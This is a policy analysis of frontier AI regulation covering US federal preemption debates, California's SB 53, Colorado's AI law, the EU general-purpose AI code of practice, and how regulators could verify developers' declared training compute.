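On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a new summary of the bill that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws and leave in place those that protect the public more. She has not released the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

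Trahan's proposal faces two competing efforts in the House. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced a separate plan on the same day as Trahan's summary. House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI legislation before they lose their majority on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Obernolte had suggested in September that the separate bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

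From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will have enough votes to pass a federal minimum standard in the House, but well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). At the December debate that Keith reported, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

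Industry objects that a floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said at the same debate that preemption was not an end in itself and that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He warned that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework will help only if it is preemptive. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest protections that states have adopted and match them nationally. He argued that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard without a broad ban on state laws.

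The objection about small businesses is weak when applied to frontier safety, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenues. The objection that state laws create a patchwork is more serious, though its weight depends on how those laws differ.

Suppose federal law requires an audit every year and Illinois requires one every six months. A developer audited every six months satisfies both. Since developers normally train one model for the whole country, Illinois's timetable would in practice apply to that model everywhere. The country would have something close to one standard, but one state's legislature would have chosen it. People in other states might reasonably object to that, even if they like the standard.

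Laws can also make incompatible demands. Schruers cited online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. For frontier AI, one state might require a developer to publish its security tests while another forbids publication to avoid helping attackers. Butler would let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct clashes between state and federal law. But this wouldn't help a developer caught between two state laws that were both stricter than federal law without conflicting with it.

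### Who decides which law is stricter

With a floor, somebody also has to compare the laws, and Broadband Breakfast's article on EPIC lists who would do so under Trahan's plan as an open question. The comparison is easy in the audit example because six months is plainly stricter than a year. It would be harder if a federal law required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while a state allowed 15 days but also required reports of near misses. A court could compare the duties one by one and keep the state's near-miss rule, or it could compare the laws as a whole and would then have to decide whether speed matters more than coverage.

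If Congress leaves the question to the courts, developers may wait years for an answer, and courts in different places may disagree. A federal agency could decide faster, but an administration that dislikes state regulation could reject every state law it reviewed.

The Clean Air Act offers a useful compromise. It generally forbids states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver if it determines that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. The agency can refuse only on limited grounds. Other states may then adopt California's standards but can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets. The public also gets a second regulator, which helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

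National politics has disrupted California's waivers. The agency withdrew part of one in 2019 and restored it in 2022, and Congress voted to cancel several others in 2025. A similar arrangement for AI would limit the number of standards, but a developer could not count on either one lasting.

### Letting one report satisfy two governments

SB 53 has its own way to avoid duplication, but only for reports of critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

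A developer that wants to use this route must tell the Office. It then complies with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal one, and any failure to meet the federal requirements also violates California law. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

This is a good design because California drops the duplicate report but keeps its power to punish a missing one. It also settles who compares the two rules. But it doesn't cover the safety framework or the report that accompanies a new model, so a developer would still owe those to California unless Congress preempted those requirements.

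Recognition between countries is more fragile, because one country may accept another's rules as written and later find that they work badly. The EU lets companies send personal data abroad more easily if it judges the receiving country's protections adequate. The EU's highest court struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. An EU decision to recognise American AI safety rules would face a similar test, and a regulator would need evidence of how the Americans enforced the rules as well as the rules themselves.

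### Carrying a standard abroad

A government with a large market can impose its standard on foreign companies without an agreement with their governments. The AI Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A Californian developer has to comply or give up its EU customers, and if it makes one model for everyone, its American customers may benefit too.

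Using market access to enforce a standard works best for duties that concern the product. A developer can delay a model's European launch or withhold the model altogether, as Meta did in 2024 with some models that handle both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation. Market access also gives the EU much less influence over a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices.

A regulator can have legal authority over a foreign company and still not know what the company is doing. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, notes that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

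Governments can exert more pressure together. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From 1990, its members stopped importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, from countries outside the treaty. From 1993, they also stopped selling CFCs to those countries and stopped buying refrigerators and other listed products containing CFCs from them.

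Without these rules, a manufacturer could have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and sold the same chemicals back to members. The rules also made staying out more costly as the treaty grew, because each new member left non-members with fewer trading partners. A country that did not join could still avoid the restrictions if it supplied data and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's controls.

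The members also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can tell little from a clean circuit board about how the factory washed it. An AI model presents much the same difficulty, because its answers don't show whether the developer guarded the weights or tested it honestly. A trade rule about how developers work would need inspections where the models are developed.

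By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed, because developing countries also received extra time and money to change their factories, and chemical companies found substitutes. There were also few producers to watch, yet a later wave of undeclared production of the chemical CFC-11 broke the rules.

### Chips and the push for a global pact

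The closest AI equivalent to CFCs is probably the advanced chip, a physical product that few companies can make and frontier developers need. A group of countries could agree to sell such chips, or rent out computing power, only where developers follow a common safety standard.

American controls on chip exports to China show that a government can restrict this trade, but also that companies can get around the restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new rule because Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The department had itself approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped.

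These controls also don't reward compliance with a safety standard. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could regain access to trade in CFCs by obeying the treaty, which gave the treaty much of its persuasive power. American export controls aim to deny China computing power, and a Chinese developer can't earn an exemption by testing its models more carefully. If governments wanted to use chips to spread a safety standard, they would have to offer access in return for compliance, and then check that recipients complied.

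No global pact yet provides for such an exchange. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU is renewing its effort to negotiate one after the American elections in November. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has separately proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the letter to EU leaders urges them to support.

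The EU has not persuaded Trump, and European officials hope that a Democratic Congress will be more receptive. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. But only the president can conclude a treaty for the United States, and the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote. If every senator took part, that would require 67 votes, and the Democrats will have 56 seats.

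## Getting developers to accept the standard without going to court

Developers can still sue to block a standard that covers all of them. A court can suspend the rule for years while it hears the case, and a state that loses may end up with no rule at all. Regulators therefore have good reason to win developers' acceptance in advance, provided they don't give away too much to get it.

Suing is cheap compared with complying. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $40 million a year for five years, a lawsuit would cost $5 million, and the developer has a one-in-five chance of getting the rule struck down at the start. The suit is worth $40 million on average, eight times its cost. Even a losing suit can pay for itself if the court suspends the rule for a year.

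Several things can make suing over the standard less attractive to a developer. A company that plans data centres years ahead may prefer a strict rule it can rely on to a lenient one that could change with the next judgment. Lead time lowers the cost of complying, because the company can make the changes during redesigns it would be doing anyway. If the rule binds its rivals equally, complying doesn't put the company at a disadvantage, and it would be paying for a lawsuit that, if won, would free its rivals too.

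A company deciding whether to challenge a rule in court also has to consider what would replace it. Shipping states accepted MARPOL's equipment rules largely because they feared that double hulls would otherwise be required. Finally, a rule can give legal protection to companies that follow it, and they would lose that protection if a court struck the rule down.

### How carmakers came to drop their lawsuits

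All of these incentives applied in 2009, when American carmakers gave up a long fight against California's limits on greenhouse gases from new cars. California had set the limits in 2004, starting with 2009 models, and about a dozen other states adopted them. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend mostly on how much fuel it burns, so carmakers argued that the limits were really fuel economy standards, which federal law forbids states to set. They sued in several states, lost in trial courts in Vermont and California in 2007, and appealed.

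California needed a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which refused one in 2008. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, so the EPA was likely to regulate them itself eventually. Carmakers faced the prospect of three sets of rules, from the EPA, the separate agency that sets fuel economy standards, and California and its allies.

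Freeman (2011), in *The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy*, argues that the court's decision, a new administration, an industry in crisis and exhaustion after thirty years of conflict made everyone ready to settle. Freeman worked on the deal in the White House, so she knew it well but was not a neutral observer. The crisis gave the government unusual power over the companies. When President Obama announced the deal on 19 May 2009, Chrysler was bankrupt, General Motors was two weeks from bankruptcy, and both needed federal money.

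The parties recorded their promises in commitment letters to the government. The table shows the main terms.

| Party | What it gave up | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Writing their rules separately | New national standards that carmakers promised not to challenge |
| California | Enforcing its own limits against carmakers that met the federal ones, through the 2016 models | Its waiver, and a national standard about as strict as its own by 2016 |
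| Carmakers | Their lawsuits, and the right to contest the waiver or a final rule that matched the announced plan | One set of cars for the whole country, and more than two years before the rules applied |

The carmakers got a stricter standard than the one Congress had set. New cars would have to average the equivalent of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016, rather than 35 by 2020.

The letters bound only those who signed them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the national association of car dealers challenged California's waiver, and a court dismissed their case in 2011. Other industries challenged the EPA's car rule because, as Freeman explains, regulating greenhouse gases from cars led inevitably to regulating them from power plants and factories. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2012.

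The settlement held for the years it covered, and the parties made a second one for 2017 to 2025. In the second, the carmakers secured a review of the later standards, to be finished by 2018. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, they asked his administration to reopen the review, and in 2020 the administration cut the required annual improvement from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent. It had already withdrawn the part of California's waiver that covered greenhouse gases. California refused to treat the weaker federal rules as equivalent to its own, which ended the single national standard.

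The carmakers then split. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW made their own agreement with California in 2019, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the administration in court. The letters couldn't bind a later president, and once the government stopped threatening anything worse, some companies no longer had much reason to support the deal. AI developers would likewise have little reason to support a federal standard if they had accepted it mainly to avoid stricter state laws and a later Congress removed those laws.

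### Counting lawsuits against negotiated rules

The car deal was one settlement under exceptional conditions. Negotiated rulemaking, a formal procedure that Congress endorsed in 1990, provides better evidence on whether negotiation prevents lawsuits. An agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and tries to agree on a draft. The agency normally proposes that draft as its rule, then invites public comment as usual.

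Supporters of negotiated rulemaking said it had cut the share of EPA rules that ended up in court from 80 percent to 20 percent. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that both numbers were wrong. The 80 percent figure came from speeches by a former head of the EPA and was not based on any analysis. The EPA issued 1,568 rules from 1987 to 1991 and faced 411 cases in the appeals courts, so opponents challenged at most 26 percent of its rules. For 220 significant rules under two major environmental laws, the rate was 35 percent. But opponents challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules, or 50 percent.

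One of the six was a rule on cleaner petrol. A trade report had called the draft "nearly litigation-proof", but within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco sued because the EPA planned to publish data about individual refiners that they wanted to keep confidential. The Institute had been on the committee. A group of tank truck companies that had not been on it also sued, because the rule made them liable for substandard fuel they carried for refiners.

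Something similar happened with a rule on wood furniture coatings. Environmental groups worried that furniture makers would switch to other harmful chemicals, so the committee agreed to list some that the industry didn't use. The furniture makers lost nothing by this, but the makers of those chemicals had no seat on the committee, and they sued. A committee of frontier developers could make the same mistake if it agreed that cloud companies should check what their customers are training, without including those companies.

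Philip Harter, a lawyer who had developed the procedure, criticised the study in 2000. According to *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001), Harter objected to how the study measured the length of rulemaking, claimed that it did not account for differences between lawsuits, and argued that negotiated rules were better anyway. Coglianese rejected all three criticisms.

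Harter was right that lawsuits differ. A water suppliers' association challenged one of the negotiated rules because it had only 45 days to file, then withdrew after further talks with the EPA. But challenges to ordinary rules also often end without a ruling. Judges decided only 29 percent of the challenges to EPA rules that reached the main appeals court from 1979 to 1990, compared with two of the six challenges to negotiated rules.

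A more serious problem is that agencies may choose to negotiate their most contentious rules, which would attract more lawsuits under any procedure. Schuck and Kochevar raise this possibility in *Reg Neg Redux* (2014), and Coglianese acknowledged it. The bias could also run the other way, because the 1990 law requires agencies to consider whether a committee is likely to reach agreement, which favours easier subjects.

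Twelve rules is also a very small sample. If negotiated rules were exactly as likely to be challenged as other significant rules, chance alone would produce six or more challenges about a fifth of the time, so the figures don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits. But if negotiation had cut the rate to 20 percent, six or more challenges would happen only about 2 percent of the time. Coglianese's more modest conclusion, that there is no good evidence that negotiating a rule keeps it out of court, still holds.

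People who negotiated EPA rules said they learned more and were more satisfied with the result than participants in ordinary rulemaking, according to a study summarised in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how much the rule benefited each participant's organisation. Satisfied companies may comply more willingly, but the study did not measure compliance. Negotiation also fails fairly often. Agencies had abandoned 13 of the 67 negotiations they had announced by the end of 1996, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998).

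### The EU's code of practice

For frontier AI, the EU first passed a binding law in general terms, then asked independent experts to work out with developers what would satisfy it. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example, but says little about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

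Thirteen experts drafted the code. Nearly a thousand participants could comment, including developers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society groups. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the Act's duties for these models took effect.

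Developers must meet their duties under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. Those that sign can demonstrate compliance by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says this will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny as well as smaller fines.

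The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act, because the code does not create a presumption of conformity. This legal rule treats a company following a recognised standard as complying unless someone shows otherwise. The Act reserves it for formal European standards, and the code is only meant to serve until they take effect, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

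By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 at the start. The number of signatures is a poor measure of success because a company that trains only small models commits to very little by signing the safety chapter.

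Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the code. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on both. Because it could sign part of the code, a frontier developer accepted the safety rules despite a dispute about copyright.

Meta refused to sign at all, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. The Act still applies to any of these companies that sells its models in Europe. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show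 the office expects developers to have signed the code or to have met the content of the code's three chapters another way.

The code gives developers a reason to accept detailed rules without suing, because a developer that got rid of the code would still have to fulfil its duties under the Act, with less idea of how to do so. But much depends on how strictly the Commission treats developers that refuse to sign. If Meta can satisfy the Commission with a short letter, the companies that signed will wonder why they took on more work.

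### A pledge that nobody can enforce

The United States tried a purely voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) says the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

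Nobody has a reason to sue over an accord like this, since a company can simply stop following it. Meta and xAI both signed, although Meta had rejected the whole European code and xAI had rejected two-thirds of its chapters. This is a good indication that signing commits a company to little when no law backs the accord. The carmakers' letters were voluntary too, but they supported binding rules, and a company that missed the emission limits faced penalties whatever it had promised.

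The accord could still be useful. External auditors might find problems, and companies that have already hired them will find it easier to comply if the law later requires audits. If a developer falsely advertised that it followed the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against it for deceiving customers. But that would punish the false advertisement and not the missing audit, and a developer could avoid the risk by not claiming to comply.

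Tam places the accord among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration has favoured over legal duties. Because it is voluntary, the accord is a weak substitute for a standard. The developers most likely to drop an expensive safeguard are those under the most pressure from competitors, and the accord does not relieve that pressure.

### How Colorado lost its law without losing in court

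Colorado shows what can happen when companies don't accept a demanding state law. Its AI Act, signed in 2024, concerned discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, rather than catastrophic risk. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the Act required risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

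In April 2026 xAI sued, arguing that Colorado's AI law was unconstitutional. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

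The same afternoon, Colorado's attorney general agreed in a joint filing with xAI not to enforce the law temporarily. Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law as Weiser agrees* that the judge approved the agreement and let the Justice Department join the suit within hours. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

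The plaintiffs got much of what they wanted in little more than a month, without a ruling on any of their arguments. The lawsuit was probably not the only cause. Polis had signed the original act with reservations, the legislature had already postponed it once, and, according to Proskauer, efforts to amend it were under way. Challenging a law is more attractive when the state's own governor doubts it, because the state may prefer to rewrite the law rather than spend years defending it.

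It also means nobody knows whether Colorado's law was constitutional. Another state that wants a similar law can't learn from the case which provisions would survive, and a company that wants to sue that state can point to a recent success.

### Where American disclosure laws are weakest

The equal protection argument would not work against California's SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois, because they don't regulate how AI treats people of different races or sexes. Their main weakness in court is that they rely on disclosure, because the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

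Courts are fairly tolerant when a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a test the Supreme Court set out in a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found that parts of two state laws probably violated the First Amendment for this reason. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other made online businesses assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content.

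A developer could argue that a safety framework is also a compelled opinion. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they decide whether a model's abilities could contribute to a catastrophe, and experts disagree sharply about how to judge that. California can answer that the framework describes the company's procedures for its own product, and that the law addresses physical harm, not the lawful speech people see online. California's answer seems stronger, but a court that applied the stricter test could still reject the law.

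Lawmakers can lower the legal risk by asking for facts. "Which biological tests did you run on this model, on what dates, and what were the scores?" is much safer than "How likely is this model to cause a catastrophe?" Answers to the first question are also easier to check. Sending reports only to the regulator may not help much, because the reports under the children's law were confidential and the court still objected.

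Developers can also challenge a standard that exposes their trade secrets. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a trade secret loses its value once it is public. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on these grounds because it could have led to the publication of each cigarette brand's ingredients. The petroleum companies objected to publishing refiners' data for a similar reason, and the EPA settled by releasing only part of the data. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which makes this challenge harder to win but also makes the published frameworks less informative.

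A developer could also claim that a law is too vague to follow, which is a stronger argument against a penalty for failing to take "appropriate" measures than against one for missing a 15-day deadline. It could claim that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce, but the Supreme Court made that claim harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Federal preemption would become a serious threat only if Congress passed a law on frontier AI.

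### Whether consent means a weaker rule

If every developer accepts a standard, a sceptic may suspect that it requires only what they were already doing. Richard Posner, a federal judge, made a version of this objection in 1996, when he said that an education official's promise to follow a negotiated agreement sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". William Funk, a law professor, complained that in such negotiations "the facts don't matter as long as everyone is happy".

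Schuck and Kochevar reply that an agency doesn't have to adopt what a committee agrees on, that the public can still comment, and that courts can still review the rule. This is only a partial answer, because courts ask whether a rule is lawful and properly explained, and a weak rule can be both. Schuck was one of the first to propose negotiated rulemaking.

Freeman and Langbein offer more direct evidence. Participants in the EPA study thought the agency was about as responsive to outside groups in ordinary rulemaking as in negotiations, and they saw big business and the EPA itself as the most influential in both. Smaller groups found negotiation harder to afford, but this didn't seem to change the outcomes. However, these are participants' impressions, and the public that a weak rule would endanger was not there to give its view.

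The car deal shows that companies will sometimes consent to a demanding standard. They accepted a target four years earlier than the one Congress had set because they expected something worse if they refused. In Colorado, by contrast, the state feared a long fight and gave up requirements in its replacement act. Whether consent weakens a rule therefore seems to depend less on the negotiation itself than on what will happen if the parties don't agree.

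The European code is harder to judge. Meta's refusal and xAI's partial refusal suggest that it requires something developers would rather not do. But its safety chapter, which calls for independent outside evaluators, excuses developers that have looked for qualified ones and found none. This exemption could be a sensible response to a shortage of evaluators or an easy way out, and the AI Office will have to see how many developers use it.

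The EU protected itself against a stalemate. If the experts had failed to finish the code by August 2025, or the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Act would have allowed the Commission to write common rules itself. Developers who disputed the drafts therefore couldn't keep the status quo by refusing to agree.

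## Finding every developer and training run the standard covers

Even if every known developer accepts a standard, the regulator still has to find out which companies and models the standard covers. The laws rely largely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and notes that none has an independent technical way to confirm that these figures are accurate or that developers disclosed every relevant run.

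### Why the laws count operations

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful legal thresholds as compromises between what lawmakers want to regulate and what is measurable. With frontier AI, lawmakers want to regulate danger, which rises gradually from one model to the next. Nobody can measure a model's danger before it exists, but a developer can calculate its training compute in advance.

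Compute also has a fairly reliable link to ability. Researchers have found that models get better at predicting text at a steady rate as developers train them with more computation and data, a pattern called scaling laws. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders can check compute without seeing a model's design, and that a threshold focuses regulation on companies with a lot of money. The second advantage is limited, at least in Europe, where they estimate that reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations costs only about $7 million.

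Developers also need to know which operations to count. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should include all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, such as fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher", a model whose answers help to train another, usually smaller, model.

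The list is reasonable, but each exclusion gives a developer a way to avoid counting some operations. Some of the inclusions are also hard to check. Erben and colleagues favoured leaving out the generation of training data, partly because it's difficult to tell from a data set whether a model wrote some of it, or which model did. The Commission includes it because the Act's preamble does, so the regulator has to trust the developer for another number.

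A company that modifies a model somebody else trained can also take on a provider's duties. The usual test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note on the guidelines by the law firm Slaughter and May. If the original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, a company could use another 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the Act's threshold, without meeting this test.

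### When a developer has to come forward

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. To work out when a developer learns this, Erben and colleagues identify six successive points at which it knows more about its final compute.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
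|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute it could use, and a rough idea of the model | Very high uncertainty |
| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The model's design, approximate size and amount of data | Compute estimates are still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | How the design performs in smaller trials | The method may still change |
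| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips set aside for it | The regulator has little time to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed the resources |
| 6. End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | The final total | It is too late for prevention |

The study recommends notification at the fourth point, when the developer has reliable figures but hasn't yet done most of the computation. The timings are approximate because developers keep their schedules private. The study's own summary says developers typically decide how much compute to allocate three to four weeks before training, rather than days to two weeks.

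The Commission's guidelines similarly say that a developer should estimate its compute before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification must give the number of operations to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring its compute in case the total rises.

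The two-week limit removes some of this early warning. A developer that commits its chips ten days before training could notify the Commission on the fourth day of the run and still meet the limit, although the Act also requires notice "without delay".

The regulator also can't learn much from an early notice about how dangerous the model will be, since the model doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest two more reports, one after training and one when the developer has finished the model. But the first notice still helps with verification, because a developer that has told the regulator it will use 20,000 chips for 90 days can't easily claim six months later that it used 3,000.

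This notification system assumes that training has a clear beginning, but there is no obvious one when a developer updates the same model week after week. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer could give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

A regulator could also keep a register of developers, whether or not they are about to train anything. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a licensing system in which developers must register before using large amounts of computing power. The regulator would then know whom to question if a registered company bought many chips but sent no notifications. Without a register, it might not know that the company was training models.

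### Two estimates of the same run

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model. The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is the maximum number of operations each chip could perform per second. U is utilisation, the share of that maximum the chips achieved. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, which lowers utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for language models.

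Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 40 percent:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

The parameter-based estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. If the developer's model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 25 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

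6 × (400 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^25 operations

The two estimates differ by less than 4 percent. Real estimates usually differ more, but Erben and colleagues report that they differ by a factor of two at most, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. The simple formula also gives results close to those of more detailed calculations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts.

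The parameter-based formula can still give a badly wrong estimate if a regulator uses the wrong number of parameters. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Using all its parameters would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much.

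Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based estimate for regulation because it works for any training method and reveals less about the developer's design and data. But they would require developers to report both estimates so the regulator can compare them.

### A false declaration that passes the test

Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips wants to avoid the EU's duties for systemic risk, so it declares that it used 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25.

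Erben and colleagues suggest that estimates more than tenfold apart would be implausible and therefore evidence of non-compliance. If the regulator's own hardware-based estimate is 6.2 × 10^25, the declared figure is too low by a factor of about eight, so the developer passes despite hiding nearly 90 percent of its compute.

A tenfold test is much too lenient if honest estimates differ by a factor of two at most. The Commission's guidelines are far stricter and require a developer to believe that its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. For a declaration of 8 × 10^24, that means a true figure between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, so the false declaration clearly breaks the rule. The top of that range is slightly above the 10^25 threshold, so a regulator could sensibly look harder at every declaration between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, where even an honest developer might have exceeded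 it.

A more careful cheat would falsify the inputs so that the two estimates agree. For example, the developer could declare 2,600 chips instead of 20,000 and 53 billion parameters instead of 400 billion. Both formulas would then give about 8 × 10^24, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the false inputs. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't reliably detect fraud, because the developer supplies the numbers.

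The regulator needs at least one figure from someone other than the developer, and the utility's meter readings are a good candidate. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking (an invented but realistic figure), 20,000 chips use about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The 2,600 chips in the false declaration would use about 8 gigawatt-hours. The AI Act already requires developers to document or estimate the energy they used, and the regulator could compare this with the meter readings.

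The developer could admit to using all the chips and electricity but claim that only 13 percent of the computing went into this model. It would say the rest went into failed experiments, safety evaluations and answering customers' questions, none of which count. A power meter can't disprove this, so the regulator would need chip-level logs or cryptographic proofs.

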